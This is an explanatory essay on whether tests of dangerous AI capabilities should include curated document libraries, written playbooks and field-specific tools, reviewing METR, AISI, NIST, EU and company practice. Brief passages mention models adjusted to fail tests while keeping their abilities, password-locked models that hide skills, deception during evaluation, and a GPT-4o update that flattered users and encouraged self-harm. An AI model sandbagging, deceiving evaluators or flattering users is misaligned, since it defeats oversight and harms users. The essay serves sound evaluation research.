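# Should dangerous capability evaluations include curated retrieval corpora and domain scaffolding?

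## The model, its software and its reference material

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-protected computer network. AI developers and government institutes run these tests mostly on a model alone or on a model inside general-purpose software. People who use the model afterwards can also give it a chosen library of documents, written procedures for the task, and tools built for one field.

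Suppose a tester gives a model the same exam three times, first with only the questions, then with software that lets it browse the web and run code, and finally with that software plus a field's reference library and working procedures. The scores will probably differ even though the model is the same, so someone has to decide which score to use as the measure of danger.

### What the result decides

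Developers use the results of dangerous capability evaluations to choose safeguards and decide whether to release a model. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open routes that have no precedent. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

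Similarly, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or if the stronger safeguards were already in place. Anthropic (2026) has since replaced it with a third version, and describes the policy as voluntary.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra, a model still in development, had done well enough on internal tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the company's latest models.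 OpenAI attributed the pause to the Astra result and a separate security incident involving the company Hugging Face, and said it would revise the framework. On September 1 it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) covered the release plans, including OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might block legitimate work by mistake. A test score that is too low therefore leaves a dangerous model with weak safeguards, while one that is too high gets in the way of ordinary users.

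OpenAI's August definition of the Critical threshold describes what a model can do and mentions no tools. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the same threshold as what the model can do "with the right tools and access". The threshold therefore includes some set-up, which directly affects how to test for it, although the wording leaves open which tools count.

### The software around a model

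A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) explains how a tool extends this: the model writes a request, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result can go back into the model's input. This software, called a scaffold or harness, gives the model tools, manages its context (the text it has as input at a given moment) and runs it in steps. In a common design, the model works in a loop, reasoning about what to do next, calling a tool and reading the result until it judges the task complete.

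Suppose a ship's engineer wants to know why a console shows no vibration readings for a pump. A model alone can offer general advice about sensors. With a general-purpose scaffold, it can also search the web for the pump's maker and run a script over a log file, but it still has no access to the shipyard's private manuals.

Building a scaffold is one form of elicitation, the work of bringing out what a trained model can do through prompts, tools, software or further training. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, lists other techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, including generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques helped about as much as five to twenty times more training compute. A tester who skips this work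 risks under-elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that shows less than it can do.

Even a "general-purpose" scaffold can take different forms. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on the same general-assistant tasks with three scaffolds: a plain loop; a planner, actor and rater; and a planner followed by a separate executor. One model's accuracy differed by as much as 28 percentage points between scaffolds, though the plain loop also had somewhat different tools, which may account for part of the gap.

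### Reference libraries

A retrieval corpus is a collection of documents from which software fetches passages to show the model. Answering with these passages in the context is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. RAG is useful because a trained model is, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, a frozen snapshot of knowledge. It contains nothing newer than its training text, and it is unreliable on private or rarely mentioned facts. Retrieval helps most with those gaps and with tasks that depend on definitions, numbers and references.

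In *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026) describe a system of this kind that they built for the shipbuilder Fincantieri. One of the company's industrial systems comes with more than 100 manuals, each containing hundreds of procedures, and many of the procedures share symptoms.

Most of the preparation happens before anyone asks a question. Software splits the manuals into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system stores these as a searchable index. When the engineer types a question, the embedding model converts that too, and the software compares the question's vector *q* with each chunk's vector *c* by cosine similarity:

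similarity = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The software pastes the closest chunks into the prompt ahead of the question, and the language model writes its answer from the combined text.

The manuals give two possible causes for the missing vibration readings. The signal cable may be loose or damaged, in which case the engineer should restore it, or the accelerometer may be faulty and need replacing. A model that never saw these manuals in training can now give both answers, and the system returns the source passages so the engineer can check the answers.

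Weber points out that in this ordinary form of retrieval, the language model plays no part in the search. In agentic retrieval, the model chooses what to look up and calls the search as a tool, possibly several times.

Retrieval can fail simply by returning the wrong documents. *SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Bosch factory, where a welding station keeps producing scrap even after someone has replaced the electrodes. A keyword search will tend to return documents about electrode maintenance, the step that has already failed. The paper's system breaks questions and fault records into parts such as station, component and error code, and experts set the weight of each part. In a trial, expert-rated answer quality was 84.1%, compared with 44.9% for ordinary vector search. "With retrieval" can therefore mean anything from a crude search to one that specialists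 have fitted to their field.

### Playbooks and specialist tools

A playbook is a set of written procedures for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts and examples. One packaged form is the "agent skill", which is a folder of instructions and other files. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new employee. At first the model's context holds only the skill's name and a short description. If the task seems to call for the skill, the model opens the main instructions, and from there it can open further files or run scripts. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF forms, which includes a script that extracts all the form fields. A playbook for the pump might hold an order of checks (cable before sensor, if the cable is quicker to test), a script that finds gaps in a sensor log, and a sample repair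 report.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills from retrieved passages because skills contain procedures and retrieval supplies facts. They concede that the boundary is not absolute. The Fincantieri manuals, for example, consist of procedures but reach the model through retrieval.

Li and colleagues also require that a skill serve a whole class of tasks, and they reject tasks whose skills give away the solution. Anyone who writes a playbook for a particular exam risks giving away the answers in the same way. The usual protection is a held-out set of test items that nobody sees while tuning the prompts, tools and reference material.

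Domain scaffolding consists of tools, workflows and instructions for one field, whereas general-purpose systems often rely on generic parts such as a web browser and a command line. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents an example built for industrial machinery, in which a coordinator divides each request among four specialist components. One reads sensor data, another matches types of failure to the sensors that would reveal them, a third forecasts from past readings and the fourth handles work orders.

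In one test question, a user asks how much energy a chiller, a large cooling machine, will use in a given week. The system has to work out which sensor measures power, fetch its history and pass that to a forecasting tool. The sensor had read zero for days because the chiller was off, so the correct answer is that the data cannot support a forecast. A capable model with a command line might also reach that answer, but with the domain scaffolding, people who know such machines have already chosen the tools and data the job needs.

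A model's added material consists of its retrieval corpora, playbooks and domain scaffolding. Its effective capability is what it achieves with that material. This is often higher than what it achieves alone, though Li and colleagues also found tasks on which skills lowered the score.

### Facts in context and facts in the weights

The model reads added material, such as a passage or a tool's output, in its context while it handles a request. Its weights, the numbers set by training, don't change. If someone removes the library, the model loses access to the facts that the library supplied.

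Fine-tuning changes the weights. *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* (2025) describes it as retraining a model on a curated dataset from the target field, so that the model internalises the field's terms and patterns. If the training works, the model could suggest the loose cable without a manual in its context. However, *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge in the weights is expensive to update and difficult to trace to its source. When the shipyard changes a pump, someone can edit the manual in a few minutes, but the fine-tuned model needs more training.

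Fine-tuning a model and giving it a library or playbook both count as elicitation. Fine-tuning produces a new model, which needs its own evaluation, but a library or playbook can be reused with other models and might raise the scores even of those released before it was written.

The phrase "fine-tuned wiki" has no settled meaning and blurs this distinction. It may mean a reference collection that someone has revised until a model can consult it easily. *LLM Wiki*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), describes something close to this, in which a model reads each new source, summarises it, updates the linked pages and notes contradictions, then later answers questions from those pages. This doesn't require changing the model's weights. But the phrase may also mean a wiki used as training text, which lets the model answer without consulting the pages. When someone reports that a fine-tuned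 wiki improved a model, readers need to know which kind they built.

### Why weaker models matter

Weaker models are usually cheaper to run. In tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash cost 44% less per task than the larger Gemini 3 Pro, even though it used more than twice as much input text. Anyone can also download many weaker models and run them on their own machines. Rossi and colleagues kept their whole system local so that no company document would go to an online service, which protects a shipyard's trade secrets. Running a model locally also prevents its developer from monitoring its use or withdrawing it later.

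A weaker model tested alone may fall below the capability threshold at which the developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. If users later add a good library and playbook, the model's effective capability could pass that threshold, which the test should have caught. Something like this happens in ordinary work, where Li and colleagues found that smaller models with skills can match larger models without them. It is less clear that the same holds in hazardous fields.

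A developer can try to allow for possible gains from later elicitation by adding a safety margin to a test result. Another consideration is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do by other means. A person who owns an expert library can read it without a model, and may already have access to a stronger model. Not everyone can put such a library together. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ widely in technical skill, knowledge of the field and computing power.

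People who accept all of this can still disagree about how to design the test. Some think testers should include domain material, because determined users can obtain it and a test without it may understate the danger. Others want to use the same general-purpose set-up for every model, so that scores stay comparable, and to add a safety margin for whatever difference specialised material might make. A third group wants testers to name the actor they are worried about and give the model only what that actor could realistically obtain and use.

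## What published testing protocols ask for

Under the main published protocols, testers should give a model good general software, and some protocols name particular tools. The protocols contain much less about reference libraries and playbooks. The closest thing to a rule about specialist knowledge comes from METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and was written when AI agents were far weaker.

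### METR's guidelines of 2024

In March 2024, METR published a beta (version 0.1) of its guidelines on elicitation, along with a set of test tasks, some software and an example of a full testing protocol. The protocol dealt with risks from autonomous systems, meaning models that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing them. METR thought its elicitation advice could also help with any other test that depends on what a model can do.

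METR wanted a score that reflects what someone could get out of a model with a plausible amount of further work. It gave three reasons for not just testing the model as it is. First, someone may fine-tune or otherwise modify the model, for example after stealing it. Second, even if nobody can modify it, it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools might achieve, and a widely released model will have many users trying. Third, the developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to do when testers actively try to improve performance.

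Evaluators start with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, then giving it the "best available scaffolding". At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing before it acts, run commands on a computer and see the output, and keep track of tasks that are too long for its context. METR supplied some baseline agents but expected AI companies to have much better ones, for instance with more advanced browsing tools. A company with several versions of its model or scaffold should use whichever performs best.

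All of this is general-purpose software. Specialist knowledge comes in at the next stage, when evaluators run the model on development tasks and sort its failures into three classes.

| Class of failure | Meaning | Some of METR's examples | What evaluators do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists, and it works on almost any kind of task | The scaffold cuts off the task instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; the model doesn't know the date | Fix it in development and in the final test |
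| Real | No obvious fix exists, and more elicitation may not help | The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept; the model lacks domain knowledge | Try to fix it in development, but let it stand in the final test |
| Trade-off | An easy fix exists for one kind of task but may cause trouble on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget; the browsing tool misreads certain websites | Either treat it as spurious, or work on it in development and then let it stand |

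A spurious failure in the final test doesn't have to count against the model. Evaluators can fix the fault and rerun the task, work around it and let the model continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Development ends once they have addressed all spurious failures and every major type of non-spurious failure. It can also end after they have addressed the five biggest causes of failure, if new types keep appearing.

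The sorting can therefore determine whether a task counts as solved, and METR included several checks on it. An outside reviewer can read the records of the final test and confirm that every failed run has an explanation and belongs in a class that allows it to count as a failure. If the model scores much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the evaluators may have tuned their set-up too closely to the development tasks. METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a model with known abilities, or on a "password-locked" model, trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

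At the end, the evaluators sign a declaration that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better on the same test. They also declare that any safety margin they used is large enough. Ideally, a second team would then try to prove them wrong.

METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It said it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method or confirmed by experiment that the three classes are natural ones. It also warned that the method may overstate a model's abilities if evaluators wrongly treat some failures as spurious.

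There is no sign that the guidelines have been replaced. METR's list of updates up to November 5, 2026 includes reviews of companies' risk reports, summaries of tests on new models and exercises in evading companies' monitoring systems, but no new edition. In July 2026, *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, still referred readers to METR's example protocol for testing agents.

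### Where a field's library belongs

METR classifies some failures from missing knowledge as real and others as spurious. A failure is real if the model lacks expertise in a technical field or a fact that matters only to a particular task. If the model lacks a few facts that would help on every task, such as the date or how its own tools work, the failure is spurious and evaluators can add those facts to every prompt.

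A retrieval corpus for a whole field falls between these two categories. Fincantieri's shipyard manuals, for example, cover too much to count as a hint for one task. But they wouldn't help with unrelated tasks such as filing a tax return, so they don't meet METR's condition that a spurious fix should work on nearly every kind of task. In a test that consists entirely of shipyard faults, though, the manuals and one instruction to search them could help with every question.

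METR designed its classes for tests of general autonomous abilities. The tasks in such a test vary widely, and it is fairly easy to tell general facts from specialist ones. But a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons or network attacks may stay within a single field. The narrower the test, the more a field's library resembles the text METR would let evaluators add for every task.

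The missing library could also count as a trade-off. METR's examples of trade-offs include an agent that guesses when it should have looked something up, and a simple tool that would help with one task although nobody could build the equivalent for every possible task. But METR also traces some real failures to weak tools where the ideal ones would take a lot of labour to create, and an expert library fits that description. The same gap might even change class during development, if the model first fails because the knowledge isn't there and then, after someone adds the library, fails because it doesn't search it.

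The choice can change the score a lot. Suppose a model solves 10 of the 20 tasks in a final test, failing six because it lacks knowledge of the field and four because it reasons badly. If the evaluators treat the missing knowledge as a real failure, the score stays at 50%. If they treat it as spurious, they can supply the missing passages and rerun those six tasks, and the score could reach 80%. METR explicitly mentions domain knowledge under real failures, which favours the lower figure, but that passage doesn't cover a library that serves the whole test.

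Evaluators could still use a library even if the failure counts as real. METR asks for a good-faith effort to reduce real failures during development, so evaluators could assemble a library then, stop changing it and use it in the final test. They could not add documents after seeing which test questions the model got wrong, because the test set would no longer be held out. It is less clear how much effort good faith requires. METR meant to measure what a model could do with moderate elicitation, and a team could reasonably decide that building a specialist library goes beyond that.

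The declaration at the end, that the evaluators know of no easy way to improve the result, is harder to get around. They can hardly make it if they know that a good library for the field exists and that another team could connect it to the model in a day, but they haven't tried it. They could allow for the library in the safety margin instead, but they would need some idea of how much it helps.

### Upper limits and typical performance

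The AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol is based on the view that testing for dangerous capabilities means testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. It is a checklist, designed so that researchers across the institute run their experiments the same way. They choose a baseline and a type of analysis, do a pilot study, and report which techniques worked and which failed. They also look for gross failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting methods that might raise its score.

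The institute's published account of the protocol lists a command line, a Python interpreter and the internet as tools. Internet access is already a form of retrieval, because the model can search whatever is public. A curated corpus differs in that someone who knows the field has picked out the useful documents. The account doesn't mention curated corpora. It mentions domain expertise only as something that malicious actors have in differing amounts and use to write prompts and judge the answers. This leaves out the case where an expert writes down what they know and passes it to someone with very little expertise.

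The AI Security Institute also thinks elicitation experiments could help with forecasting, because what a model achieves now with a lot of help may indicate what later models will do. If so, testing a model with an expert library could be useful even when no likely attacker has one. The result would be better evidence of how soon models might no longer need the library than of how dangerous the tested model is now.

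Britain also belongs to the international network that produced the July 2026 guide, along with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States. The network was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as the network's first document on best practice. The guide is for third-party evaluators, who often have small budgets. It covers automated tests, in which software marks a model's answers to multiple-choice or open-ended questions.

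The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines elicitation more loosely than the British institute does, saying that it "does not always mean trying to assess the upper-bound of capabilities". Evaluators should instead elicit the model's abilities to the level that suits what they are measuring. Those who want to know how a customer-service assistant will perform should test it under conditions close to ordinary use, while those looking for the upper limit may need to revise the prompts over several runs, for instance to reduce refusals.

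This definition doesn't help evaluators much in deciding what material to add until they have settled what the test is for. Testing whether a model can help a novice carry out a cyberattack and testing the most it could contribute to one are both reasonable, but they call for different libraries, and the first may call for none. The network does tell evaluators to define the capability precisely and in advance, and to state what they have left out. Evaluators who followed that advice would at least have to say whether they were testing the model alone or the model with a field's reference material.

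The network says comparisons between models should always use the same marking. The prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find out what each model is capable of, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities. The same reasoning might apply to a playbook that one model can follow and another can't, although the network discusses only prompts and settings here.

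It gives the most detail on settings that control randomness in the model's output, the amount of reasoning, the company or server that runs the model, and whether safeguards are on. A reference library isn't among them. It discusses searching mainly as a way to cheat. The network warns that models may look up benchmark answers online, and advises evaluators to switch off internet access where the test doesn't need it. Doing so would also remove the model's access to legitimate reference material, unless the test came with its own library.

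The guide also excludes the kinds of test in which added material probably matters most: agentic tests, expert capability assessments, and human uplift studies. Expert capability assessments need specialists to judge whether a system can do professional-level work, and human uplift studies measure how much AI helps people with a task compared with, say, an internet search. The network notes that many of its practices also apply to agentic tests, and refers evaluators to METR's protocol, among other sources, for those tests. An evaluator who consults that protocol about a domain library will find its failure classes, which leave a gap between them.

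### The American drafts

The network also refers evaluators to a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST announced the draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The network was still citing this first public draft in July. The draft's practices are voluntary and cover agent systems as well as language models.

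Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's four principles for designing a test as comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. External validity means that the test resembles real use. Performance optimisation is NIST's name for what most other testers call elicitation. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from an organisation that wants independent safety credentials for AI agents, adds that the draft treats the agent's scaffold as one of a test's settings. The draft also covers budgets for tokens, time and cost, and when an open-ended task should stop.

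A specialist library could put these principles in conflict. It may raise performance and bring the test closer to how some people would use the model, but it costs money to build and makes the new score hard to compare with older ones. According to the Princeton comment, the draft notes that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour. This gives someone testing for dangerous capabilities a reason to put performance ahead of comparability. Neither the comments nor NIST's announcement mention any advice in the draft on reference libraries or domain knowledge.

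The Princeton University researchers want NIST to add reliability as a fifth principle. They studied 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that the same agent frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under the same conditions, so they run each task five times. Repeated runs also matter when comparing performance with and without added material. If a model solves a task in one run out of five without a playbook and in four out of five with it, a single run of each could show a large gain, no change or a loss.

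NIST's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026, SP 2400-801), is open for comment from November 24, 2026 to February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that American federal agencies now use for AI. Uplift studies bear directly on the value of a library, because the comparison group can have the documents too. If people with the library alone do about as well as people with the library and a model, the model adds little marginal risk. Testing the model without a comparison group can't show this, with or without the library.

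### The European Code of Practice

The wording with the most legal weight is in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission says is relevant only to a limited number of companies with the most advanced models. The Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies comply with the AI Act. Companies can comply in other ways, but the Act's obligations are law. They took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement by the Commission due to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

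Appendix 3.2 of the chapter covers elicitation, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, summarises it in a November 2025 comparison of AI companies. According to this summary, companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. They must also "match both the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected use context". Examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and changing the model's rate limits, scaffold, tools or the amount of computing it uses while answering.

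These examples include neither libraries nor playbooks, but a test could easily need them to match the expected context of use or the resources of likely misuse actors. If a company sells a model to laboratories with a search tool over the scientific literature, a test without that tool doesn't match the expected context of use. If a likely misuse actor could obtain a set of expert procedures and connect it to the model, the test should arguably include something equivalent. Of the texts discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring added material.

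The two requirements can also call for different set-ups. A model for hospital staff might normally run with a medical library that would be useless to an attacker, who might instead have material that no ordinary customer would want. In that case, a company may need to run the test more than once. The summary does not specify how a company should decide what a misuse actor is capable of, so two companies with similar models could choose very different set-ups and each believe it had met the requirement.

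### What companies report

Company frameworks can leave the test set-up open. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks does not specify the tools. The companies' reports on individual models show more clearly what testers have done.

The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies against Appendix 3.2, using one recent model from each. It found relevant elicitation methods in the material from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It marked Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud "Not Mentioned". Those companies may have done some elicitation without publishing it, but outsiders cannot tell whether their scores reflect a serious attempt to bring out what the models could do.

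All three companies that reported elicitation gave their models tools for cybersecurity tests. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a code editor and a terminal, and its scaffold automatically summarised earlier work so that the model could continue long tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-5 several attempts at each problem and scored some hacking exercises by pass@12, which counts a problem as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. Google DeepMind allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests, and its scaffold had the model reason step by step and reflect on its own work.

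Several of these practices resemble METR's advice. Anthropic revised its prompts for tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons after analysing the cases in which the model had failed, much as evaluators following METR's advice would do with development tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested "helpful-only" versions of their models, which are trained to be helpful but not to refuse dangerous requests. METR classes ethical refusals as spurious failures, so removing them before the test is consistent with its advice.

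The reports differ in how much a reader can check. OpenAI said it used custom training, scaffolds and prompts "where relevant", but according to the Future of Life Institute, its GPT-5 report doesn't specify which tests used which technique. Google DeepMind gave more detail on some of its AI research tests, reporting that it ran either 43 attempts of 45 minutes or 16 attempts of two hours. Another team could at least try to give a different model the same amount of time.

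No company's entry in the comparison mentions a curated library or a written playbook. Anthropic's entry lists "tools and agentic harnesses" for its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that phrase could cover anything from an ordinary web browser to a set of specialist biology programs with built-in literature search. A low score would be much more reassuring if the model had the specialist programs.

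## The case for testing with domain material

The case for adding a field's library, playbooks and tools to a test is that a model that fails a task might have succeeded with a better tool or reference document. Evaluators therefore learn much less from a failure than from a success, which shows that the model can do the task with the set-up they used. If they test the model alone, they can't infer from a low score what people who have such material could do with the model.

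### Scores as lower bounds

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance. One of their examples is a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The Naptime team pointed out that the original testers had not tried to elicit the model's best performance, so a careful evaluator would probably leave a smaller gap.

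Barnett and Thiergart also discuss in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up facts or skills from the text in its context. A model may have only some of the skills that a dangerous task requires, and it is hard to predict whether the model could learn the rest this way. This point bears more directly on added material than the Naptime result does, since people write playbooks to supply missing steps. However, the paper doesn't discuss libraries or playbooks.

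The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving.

Users can keep improving their set-ups long after the test. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that AI companies already test with strong scaffolds, and that the gap is in when they retest. They mostly reassess a model after a training event, such as the end of a post-training run. If someone publishes an excellent playbook six months after release, no training event prompts a new test. OpenAI's framework covers part of this gap. The company says it monitors new elicitation techniques, and it reassesses a model after significant changes in how it offers the model, such as allowing fine-tuning. But OpenAI decides for itself whether an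 outsider's playbook is good enough to justify another test.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has a test of 200 tasks in a hazardous field and has decided in advance that a model scoring 50% or more needs stronger safeguards. Its new model solves 70 tasks alone, or 35%. With a library and a playbook that specialists have prepared, it solves 110, or 55%.

A developer who sees only the first score will probably release the model with ordinary safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews automated test results. If the scores are below preset levels, the committee may conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend no further action. A developer who sees the second score will hold the model back until the stronger safeguards are ready, or at least order more thorough tests. If users can obtain similar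 material, the first developer will have given them a system above the threshold with safeguards meant for one below it.

A safety margin of at least 15 percentage points might have prevented the mistake. With a margin of 10, the developer would have treated the model as scoring 45% and released it anyway. Someone who has never tested a model with a library has little basis for choosing 15 over 10, and this is perhaps the best practical reason to run the richer test at least sometimes.

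The 55% score with the library is also only a lower bound, because someone may build a better library and reach 65%. This doesn't change the decision here, since 55% is already over the 50% threshold. But if the model had scored 45% with the library, the developer would have run a more demanding test and still have no proof that users couldn't reach 50%.

The example also assumes that 50% means the same thing in both tests. Perhaps the developer chose that figure because a model that could do half the tasks unaided could guide a novice. A score of 55% with an expert library might then indicate less danger, since the novice would need the library too. A developer who adds material to the test has to check that the threshold still makes sense for the model and material together.

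### Releases that cannot be undone

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct some mistakes after release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it has published that model's weights. People download the model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone, and nobody can reliably stop them from using or sharing their copies.

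A low test score is less reassuring for a model with published weights than for one the developer can withdraw. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the April 2025 text, rates biological, chemical and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that a developer can withdraw, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happened. If the weights are published, the developer can't withdraw the model even after someone notices misuse. A test before release therefore has to allow for every library and playbook that people may write while the model is in use, possibly for years.

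Evaluators can often fine-tune a model or use a version without safety training, while ordinary users can't. Barnett and Thiergart note that publishing the weights puts attackers on essentially the same footing as evaluators. Attackers may also have more time, and some may know the field better.

The problem has become more pressing as open models have improved. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls it the "irreversibility dilemma" and says the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones has narrowed considerably.

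One response is to lower the threshold for open releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends that developers assess the most that users could get out of the weights. It also recommends treating an open model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one. In the invented example, the developer might keep the 50% threshold for a hosted model and use 30% for published weights. The model would then cross the threshold with the 35% it scored alone, and nobody would need to build a library. However, the developer would also hold back some models that no library could make dangerous.

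The argument from irreversible release is weaker if equally good open models are already available. A new library can raise the effective capability of those older models too, and withholding one more model won't prevent that. Tse and colleagues accept that releasing a model no better than existing open ones adds little marginal risk, but warn that small increases can add up over many releases, even when each release looks acceptable compared with the last.

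### Memory and the use of documents

Some developers try to make a model safer by removing hazardous text from its training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences for open models, because users can't reactivate something the model never learned. If the filtering works, the model should do badly on a closed-book test, where it has to answer from memory, but its users may not have to rely on its memory.

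Casper and colleagues point out that a model can provide harmful information without having learned it in training. They cite *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which a model trained without text on biological threats could still answer questions about them when the answers were in its context. A closed-book test would have missed that ability. The more thoroughly a developer has filtered the training data, the more a closed-book score could understate what the model can do when given a document.

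Developers still use closed-book tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other models on biological knowledge, asking each question in a single turn without tools or examples. The results helped support the developer's conclusion that Beam has a "Limited" effect on the risk of biological weapons, as did outside evaluations. Questions of this kind can show which model remembers more, but not which would be more useful to someone with a collection of technical papers.

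The human scores used for comparison can have the same limitation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives an expert baseline of 60.5% on one set of biology questions. The two experts who set it had up to a week but no outside resources, although experts routinely look things up at work.

An open-book test has its own weakness, because a person could read the answer in the document without the model. The model matters more if the person wouldn't know which documents to look for or how to combine them, but a model that lacks knowledge of the field may also do this poorly. Human experts are better than other people at searching for answers in their own field. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, but know of no direct test in large ones. If it is true, filtering would give some protection even against users who have a library, though only a test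 that includes a library could show how much.

### How far the supporters go

Many researchers and institutions accept that tests give lower bounds on a model's capabilities and that evaluators should use good tools. Far fewer discuss giving a model a curated library of hazardous documents, and none of the sources in this section recommends it as a standard part of testing.

OpenAI wants its evaluations to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract. It therefore uses the "best presently-available scaffolds", a version of the model that rarely refuses, and fine-tuning if it plans to publish the weights. It doesn't mention curated libraries. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its study of the most harm gpt-oss might enable, the agents had only basic browser and terminal tools.

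The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidance, advises developers to maximise performance through prompts, scaffolding, fine-tuning "or other means". "Other means" could include a curated retrieval corpus, but the draft doesn't specifically mention one.

The biology literature also supports testing more than the bare model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds that scaffolding for planning and tool use can make a system more capable than the model alone, and can even enable assistance that the model alone would restrict. But the review also reports limited evidence from controlled studies that general-purpose models substantially increase threat-related capability beyond what internet access already allows. A higher score with a scaffold is therefore not enough to show a large increase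 in real danger.

Tse and colleagues recognise that retrieval can get around data filtering, but the worst-case tests they describe mostly involve modifying the model itself. They also advise developers to test again after material changes in a model's use of tools. Casper and colleagues come closest to making the case for domain material because they want researchers to compare retrieval-augmented models on complex real-world tasks. But they present this as an open research question and don't ask every evaluator to do it.

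Someone who already accepts testing with strong scaffolds could reasonably include libraries too, because an attacker may use both. But a library of dangerous knowledge takes specialists to assemble and could cause harm if it leaked, whereas a terminal is useful in almost any test and reveals nothing hazardous.

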